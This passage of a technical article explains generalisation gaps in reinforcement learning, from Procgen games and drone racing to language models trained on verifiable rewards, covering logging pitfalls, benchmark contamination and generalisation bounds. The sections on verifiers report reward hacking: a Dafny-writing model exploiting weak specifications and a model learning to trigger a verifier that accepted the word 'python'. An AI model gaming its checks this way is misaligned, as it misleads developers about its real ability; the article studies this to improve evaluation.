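The right-hand column lists exploration scores, not game rewards, so the table does not show that exploring agents play the games better. The agents' training scores were close to those of hand-designed explorers, such as one that follows a wall through a maze, so poor exploration does not explain the small gaps.

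To use exploration to earn game reward, the ExpGen algorithm also trains ten policies on the ordinary reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. If they disagree, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where they agree again. The number is random because a fixed number could leave the agent moving back and forth between two places, with the exploring policy and the ten policies undoing each other's moves.

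The average returns show where ExpGen raised the test return and where it mainly lowered the training return:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | ExpGen, training | ExpGen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The gap between training and test return was smaller with ExpGen than with PPO in all five games. In Maze and Heist, both returns rose, and the test return rose a great deal. PPO's test return in Heist was below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for a random policy. In Miner, nearly all of the narrowing came from a lower training return. In Plunder, the gap fell from 1.6 to 0.3, but the agent did worse on new levels. ExpGen also needs eleven trained policies instead of one.

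### Value estimates that identify levels

PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy, and the two often share most of a network. Raileanu and Fergus argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that sharing can cause overfitting, because predicting the return may require details irrelevant to choosing an action.

Two CoinRun levels can look alike at the start except for their backgrounds, even if the coin is 100 steps away in one and 400 in the other. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999 per step, the correct values are 9.05 and 6.70. The right action is the same in both, but a network that treats the levels alike can do no better than predict the average, 7.88, which is off by about 1.17 for each level. To remove that error, the network has to tell the levels apart by their backgrounds. If the policy uses the same layers, it can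 start to depend on the background as well.

Raileanu and Fergus propose two separate networks. One predicts the value and is not used to choose actions. The other contains the policy and also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that situation. The advantage depends less than the value does on how much of the level remains. A further version, IDAAC, trains the policy network so that a second program cannot predict from the network's internal signals which of two images came earlier in an episode. This makes the network less likely to track how much of the level remains.

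Zisselman and colleagues' comparison includes IDAAC:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 7.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

In BigFish and Plunder, IDAAC made the agents much better on new levels. In Maze, it cut the gap from 3.5 to 0.8 without changing the test return. The right moves in a maze depend on its layout, so ignoring level-specific details does not help there.

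These results do not isolate the effect of separate networks, since IDAAC also includes the training against time information. Separation is evidently not enough by itself. PPG, another algorithm in the comparison, separates policy and value training in a different way, but in Climber it returned 10.2 in training and only 2.8 on the test. Plain PPO returned 6.9 in training and 5.4 on the test.

The same reasoning suggests a second explanation for why prioritised level replay helps. Garcin and colleagues point out that a network can predict the value perfectly on every training level only if it can tell the levels apart. A low value error may therefore mean that the network has begun to recognise a level, and replay then samples other levels more often. In their Procgen experiments, sampling by value error reduced the classifier's accuracy at identifying levels from 49% to 35%, which fits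 this account.

### Designing levels in 2026

More recent work on level design looks for the rare levels that teach a skill the agent lacks. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, study mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so it seldom needs the key, but the test mazes always require it.

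The DEGen generator builds a maze while the agent explores it, filling in squares only as they come into view, so the generator can more easily learn which squares caused difficulty. Its reward estimates the agent's regret by comparing the return the agent was on course to get with the highest value the agent's network had predicted shortly before. If the predicted value rises to 0.8 when the agent picks up the key and then drops to 0.2, the agent has probably wasted a good opportunity. A level the agent has never solved scores zero, which discourages the generator from building impossible mazes.

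With training mazes of 13 by 13 squares, DEGen agents succeeded in 93% of attempts on eight hand-designed test mazes, compared with 52% for agents trained on random mazes. Prioritised level replay reached 84% with the new regret estimate, but only 29% and 3% with two older ones. Choosing levels by a poor score can therefore be much worse than choosing them at random. When the training mazes grew to 21 by 21, the success rate fell to 80% for DEGen and 43% for replay with the new estimate. DEGen took almost four times as long to train as replay.

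The methods ranked differently in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places. Agents trained on random levels solved none of the 20 test puzzles. The best method was ACCEL, which makes small changes to levels that already score well, combined with one of the older regret estimates. Its agents succeeded in about half of all attempts but never solved four of the puzzles. DEGen came close to that success rate. Most random Sokoban levels can't be solved, because a single unreachable box makes a level impossible. ACCEL can start from a level that works and add one box at a time.

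In a test outside games, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one drone-racing policy on many simulated tracks at once (*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*). On unseen tracks it succeeded 69.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the previous best method and 0% for policies trained on a single track. A version that steered mainly by camera images succeeded 60.8% of the time. The main policy also completed all four real-world tracks the researchers built.

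The single-track policies appear to have memorised one flight path. When the researchers added a gate to the figure-of-eight track, directly on the drone's existing path, the drone flew through the gate and then crashed. Another policy turned the wrong way on a new track because its training track had required that turn.

On each familiar track, the general policy took between 9% and 37% longer per lap than a policy trained on that track alone. This loss of specialised skill is small compared with the specialists' crashes on other tracks. After further practice on a single track, the general policy matched or beat the specialists' lap times with less than a quarter of the training they needed.

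Green and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and scored each version by its success rate divided by its lap time. Their generator places gates along a smooth curve, so that a drone can always fly the track. Placing gates at random lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.081. Some of the test tracks came from a generator too, so part of the smooth curve's advantage may be that it made the training tracks more like the test tracks. In runs without a weight penalty, replacing a track once the agent stopped improving on it raised the score by 10%, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3%.

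### Combining remedies

Combining two remedies sometimes raises the test return by more than the sum of their separate gains. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel combined prioritised level replay with UCB-DrAC, which learns during training which image changes to use for data augmentation. Replay alone raised the average Procgen test return by 28% and UCB-DrAC alone by 30%, but together they raised it by 76%. In Dodgeball, the test return was 1.8 with replay, 5.1 with UCB-DrAC and 10.3 with both. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC kept IDAAC's test return of 18.5 in BigFish and almost all of ExpGen's gain in Heist.

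Other combinations add little. In CoinRun, combining data augmentation, batch normalisation and a weight penalty was only slightly better than using one of them, probably because they address the same weakness. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining added randomness with other methods and could not explain why. The strength of a remedy also matters. In drone racing, a weight penalty of 10⁻⁵ gave the best results, while 10⁻⁴, the best value in CoinRun, harmed performance or made training unstable.

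Memory can help with one cause of failure and worsen another. An exploring agent needs memory to know where it has been, but memory also gives an agent another way to recognise its training levels, as in the maze with hidden walls. When Zisselman and colleagues gave memory to agents trained on the ordinary reward, the agents did worse. In drone racing, Green and colleagues found that memory lowered the score by 13%, though they suspect that their drone didn't need it.

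Exploring at test time is also a poor choice where mistakes cause serious damage. A wrong turn in a maze adds a few steps, but a crash at racing speed often destroys a drone. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a second ensemble that estimates how good each action is, so that the agent can rule out dangerous actions before it explores.

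## Comparing training reward and held-out reward in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems and coding. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The comparison between training and held-out results works as it does in games, but the training log is even less reliable, and the model may have already encountered the test questions.

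### Prompts as levels, answers as episodes

The language model is the policy, and each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action. A prompt takes the place of a level, and one sampled answer is an episode. A program called the verifier checks the complete answer and gives a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With these rewards, the average return is the share of answers that pass. If the model uses tools or makes several attempts, the whole run counts as one episode.

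The model before reinforcement learning, measured on the same prompts with the same settings, is a better baseline than a model that writes random tokens, which would solve almost nothing.

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

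If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### A worked example from formal verification

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. The reward was 1 if the program passed verification, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. There were 618 training prompts and 265 validation prompts.

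| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.022 | – |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.014 |
| Step 500 (final) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.213 |

From step 430 to step 500, training reward rose by 0.157 and validation reward fell by 0.042. Step 430 is the checkpoint to keep because it did best on prompts outside the training set, although choosing by training reward alone would have meant keeping step 500.

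The evidence that the model got worse on new prompts is weak, though. Validation used one answer per prompt, so each validation figure has a standard error of about 0.03, and a fall of 0.042 could be chance. Step 430 also had the highest of about 100 validation measurements, so its 0.581 is probably a little too high.

The training figure comes from the log, so the difference of 0.213 is not quite a generalisation gap either. Each training step used 16 prompts with 8 answers each. If 0.752 describes a single step, its standard error could be from 0.04 to 0.11, depending on how often answers to the same prompt succeed or fail together. Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of one reduces the noise but doesn't change the expected reward. To measure the gap, Tan would need to re-measure the training reward.

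### When the verifier is wrong on both sets

The validation reward also overstated what the model could do. Tan read the logged answers to five validation prompts and found that some specifications were too weak. One, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0. Another included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

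These tricks earned reward on held-out prompts because those prompts had the same flaws as the training prompts. A held-out set from the same source cannot reveal the problem, as in CoinRun when the coin is always at the right-hand end.

Tan then had another language model rate the specifications in a larger collection, kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks and trained again. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 at step 150. Training reward at those two steps was 0.197 and 0.090, so training reward minus held-out reward was −0.050 and −0.007. The first difference is within the noise. The fall in held-out reward is too large to be chance, but training reward fell too, so the cause was a general decline in the policy rather than overfitting, and the step 120 checkpoint is the better one to keep.

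In another experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. By the end, it solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks. This result is hard to compare with the earlier runs because the model was larger and the reward was new. The extra attempts probably contributed little, since 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

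Verifiers can also make mistakes of their own. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and give a formula for the simplest case, where errors are random. If the verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, then:

measured reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true accuracy

If a grader accepts a fraction f = 0.1 of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m = 0.2 of right ones, a model that is right 80% of the time in training and 60% of the time on held-out prompts gets an average reward of 0.66 in training and 0.52 on held-out prompts. The measured gap is 0.14, while the true gap is 0.20. Random grading errors shrink the gap in this way when the error rates are the same on both sets.

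Verifier errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one controlled experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Because the trick works on any prompt, that verifier would give high rewards on both training and held-out prompts. A stricter verifier for the held-out set can reveal the problem. In another of the studies, unit tests that accepted wrong programs raised training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20.

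### Why the training log is a poor guide

Training and evaluation often use different settings to sample answers. The software divides the model's scores for the possible tokens by a number called the temperature before choosing one, and a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

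Small differences in these settings add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer depends on 20 tokens, and the model gives the right token a 95% probability each time. With unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, the model gets all 20 right in 36% of attempts. With top-p at 0.7, only the most likely token remains at each of these points, so the model always succeeds. If the most likely token were wrong at any of them, the model would always fail.

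*DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, reports training reward and test accuracy on different scales, so the two can differ even when performance is the same. Its training reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model with accuracy p has an average reward of 2p − 1. A model that is right 30% of the time in both training and testing would have an average training reward of −0.4 and a test accuracy of 30%.

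The training reward also includes a penalty for long answers. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. The test score, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, depends only on whether the answer is correct.

The biggest distortion can come from DAPO's filter, which the paper calls dynamic sampling. The model answers each prompt 16 times. The software discards any prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, because their advantages would be zero, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The share of prompts that the model always solves rises during training, so the filter removes more and more correct answers.

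In this constructed example, the model improves while the reward on the remaining prompts falls:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts always solved | 20% | 60% |
| Prompts sometimes solved | 30%, with accuracy 0.5 | 25%, with accuracy 0.4 |
| Prompts never solved | 50% | 15% |
| Accuracy on all prompts | 35% | 70% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 50% | 40% |
| Average ±1 reward after filtering | 0.0 | −0.2 |

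Accuracy on similar held-out prompts would double from 35% to 70%, while the reward logged from the filtered batches would fall from zero to a negative value. Unlike a method that seeks out hard levels, the filter removes both the easiest and the hardest prompts, so it can also raise the logged reward, as it does early in this example. DAPO computes rewards before it filters, so developers can avoid the problem by logging the reward for every sampled answer.

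In *DAPO*'s experiments, adding the filter as the last of several changes raised the AIME score from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter steers training towards problems of medium difficulty. For example, a model that solves a prompt 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of answering it correctly at least once in 16 tries, so the filter usually discards that prompt.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's filter limited further progress after accuracy peaked around step 75. The paper's explanation is doubtful because it requires that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the worse ones, whereas DAPO discards whole prompts.

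Developers still use the filter, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it. The paper reports each algorithm's best checkpoint over 200 steps, which can inflate the scores.

### Moving agents to other environments

Held-out prompts test a model on new tasks of the kind it was trained on. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) also tested agents in environments they had never trained in. They used language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and five text environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

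Within one environment, the agents generalised well. A 7B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks went from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. The gains elsewhere were much smaller. The table shows how the 7B models' scores changed from those of the same model before training:

| Trained on | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 | −2.43 (ALFWorld) |
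| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 | −9.81 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 | +1.00 (SearchQA) |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 | −1.60 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 | −18.34 (WebShop) |

A model's change in score from before training is more informative here than the difference between its scores in two environments. After training on WebShop, the 7B model scored 86.50 there and 24.13 in ALFWorld. It had scored 26.56 in ALFWorld before training, so its score there fell by only 2.43 points, a small part of the 62-point difference between the two environments.

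The negative average for BabyAI comes entirely from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. In the other three environments, the model gained 1.80 points on average. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. An agent that comes to rely on the list may choose invalid actions where there isn't one. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the 3B model trained on BabyAI nearly doubled its WebShop score, from 15.30 to 28.36. Its score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.19 to 4.50.

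Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses to be the rule. They trained an 8B Llama model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. They averaged the last four checkpoints of each run and repeated each run with three seeds. These results are for a model that had first learned from example runs in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory:

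| Trained on | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Success fell in all twelve combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment. The two studies' results may differ because their models had different prior training. Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained in three of the four environments and had skills to lose, whereas Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models that could still learn the basics of acting in an environment. The models also came from different families, and no experiment has tested these explanations separately.

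Larger gains in the training environment do not fully explain the losses elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues trained a model longer on Sokoban, until its gain there reached 68.4 points, it still ranked higher in unfamiliar environments than the models trained on WebShop or ALFWorld.

They propose that environments preserve other skills better if they show the agent more information and require longer plans. The evidence on planning is slight. They measured plan length by the average number of steps in a run, which was 42.0 in ALFWorld, the worst environment, and 43.5 in SciWorld, the best.

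The evidence on information is better because the researchers tested it directly. They added irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in half of its training runs. In all six comparisons, total success in the other environments rose, by 6% to 33% based on the published success rates. Performance in the training environment hardly changed in most cases.

### Test questions that the model may have seen

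A language model is pretrained on a large part of the internet before reinforcement learning begins, and that text may include the test benchmark. The model may therefore have been trained on the benchmark's questions even if they are absent from the reinforcement learning prompts.

Suspicion grew when models improved after training on meaningless rewards. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If a coin toss decides each reward, the average training reward stays at 0.5 whatever the model does, even as its benchmark score rises.

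*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and reports the same improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but little benefit or even harm in a Llama model. It attributes the difference to contamination, meaning that the test questions were probably already in Qwen's training data. Some of the gain may also come from the model adapting to the standard prompt format, which made Qwen do much worse before this training.

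In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination by giving models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 but none of the newer AIME 2025 problems. A Llama model answered 2.8% and 0%. AIME problems are harder, which could explain some of the difference between the benchmarks, but it is hard to see how a model could answer so many incomplete MATH-500 problems unless it had seen them before.

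Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. This is consistent with Qwen getting better at retrieving stored answers without understanding the questions any better. The two measures did not diverge in this way for Llama.

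Yan and colleagues also copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the original one and traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20. For these tests, they counted every question whose answer changed from wrong to right as leaked. Some of those answers may have improved for other reasons, such as better formatting.

Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the gains in accuracy. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues treat as free of leaks, accuracy still rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no test questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper suggests that the instruction brings out abilities the model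 already has and that some random updates reinforce them. It reports the same pattern in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes another mechanism. GRPO clips each update to limit how far it can change the model, and under random rewards the clipped updates mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The paper also argues that its training data were new to Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems before.

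A run with random rewards is a useful control whichever explanation is right. Shao and colleagues reported a gain of 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than with random rewards.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Tu and colleagues accept that this kind of training works but argue that many reported gains in reasoning are provisional until tested with three kinds of control.

First, a fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts at each problem. Some reports give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 30% and pass@8 is 94%. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with an untrained model's pass@1 would therefore show a large gain even if training had done nothing. Tu and colleagues ask for curves that show accuracy at each number of attempts, with the same sampling settings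 for both models and at least three seeds.

They also re-tested published models under the same settings, with 32 answers per question. On AIME 2024, one small model's score fell from a reported 46.70 to 30.94, while the DAPO model's rose from 50.00 to 51.56. Seeds and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points.

The second control is for unanswered questions. In a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A model that guesses more often can thus score higher without knowing more. A version trained on worked examples left 76 unanswered, so this change is not unique to reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues therefore want reports to include the number of unanswered questions, accuracy on the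 questions both models attempted, and a measure of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If another language model grades the answers, the experimenter should also check whether changing the grading instructions changes the scores.

The third is a check for contamination, done by prompting the model with partial questions and searching for overlapping text, plus at least one benchmark that shows no sign of contamination.

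These controls make it fairer to compare a trained model with its starting point, but measuring the generalisation gap also requires re-measuring the training reward.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a guarantee about new prompts from the training prompts alone. Their bound depends on how far one can compress the change that training made to the model. A change that fits into a few hundred bytes has little room for memorised answers. With probability at least 1 − δ:

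expected reward on new prompts ≥ average reward on training prompts − Δ × (1 + √(1/n)) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled per prompt, Δ is the range of the reward, and C is the size in bits of the compressed change.

If the change takes up 2,000 bits, rewards lie between 0 and 1, n is 64 and δ is 0.05, then with the 456,285 prompts in the study's maths dataset, the expected reward on new prompts is at most 0.044 below the training average. With Tan's 618 prompts, the bound would be 1.2 below the training average. That is more than the whole range of the reward, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

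Ordinary training changes far too many numbers for the bound to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B normally, then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The compressed copies kept 84–97% of the first copy's performance. In maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed copy's actual score.

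The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will meet in use.
- The reward has fixed limits, and the same answer to the same prompt always earns the same reward.
- Any tools behave predictably or have randomness that does not depend on the model. Live services that change over time do not qualify.
- The model in use is the compressed one.

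The proof also assumes the original model was fixed before the training prompts were drawn, so it doesn't hold for a model that had already memorised them. The average has to cover all the training prompts or a random sample of them, so a log of filtered batches isn't enough. The bound applies to the verifier's reward, so if weak specifications like those in Tan's first dataset are also common when the model is used, a model that exploits them can satisfy the bound.

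When there are labelled prompts that were not used to train or choose the model, a simpler bound applies that does not depend on the size of the change. With 1,000 such prompts and one answer to each, true accuracy is at most 3.9 points below measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. This bound is tighter than the compression bounds, works for a model of any size, and can cover a new domain if the prompts come from it. The compression bound is mainly useful when every available prompt has gone into training.
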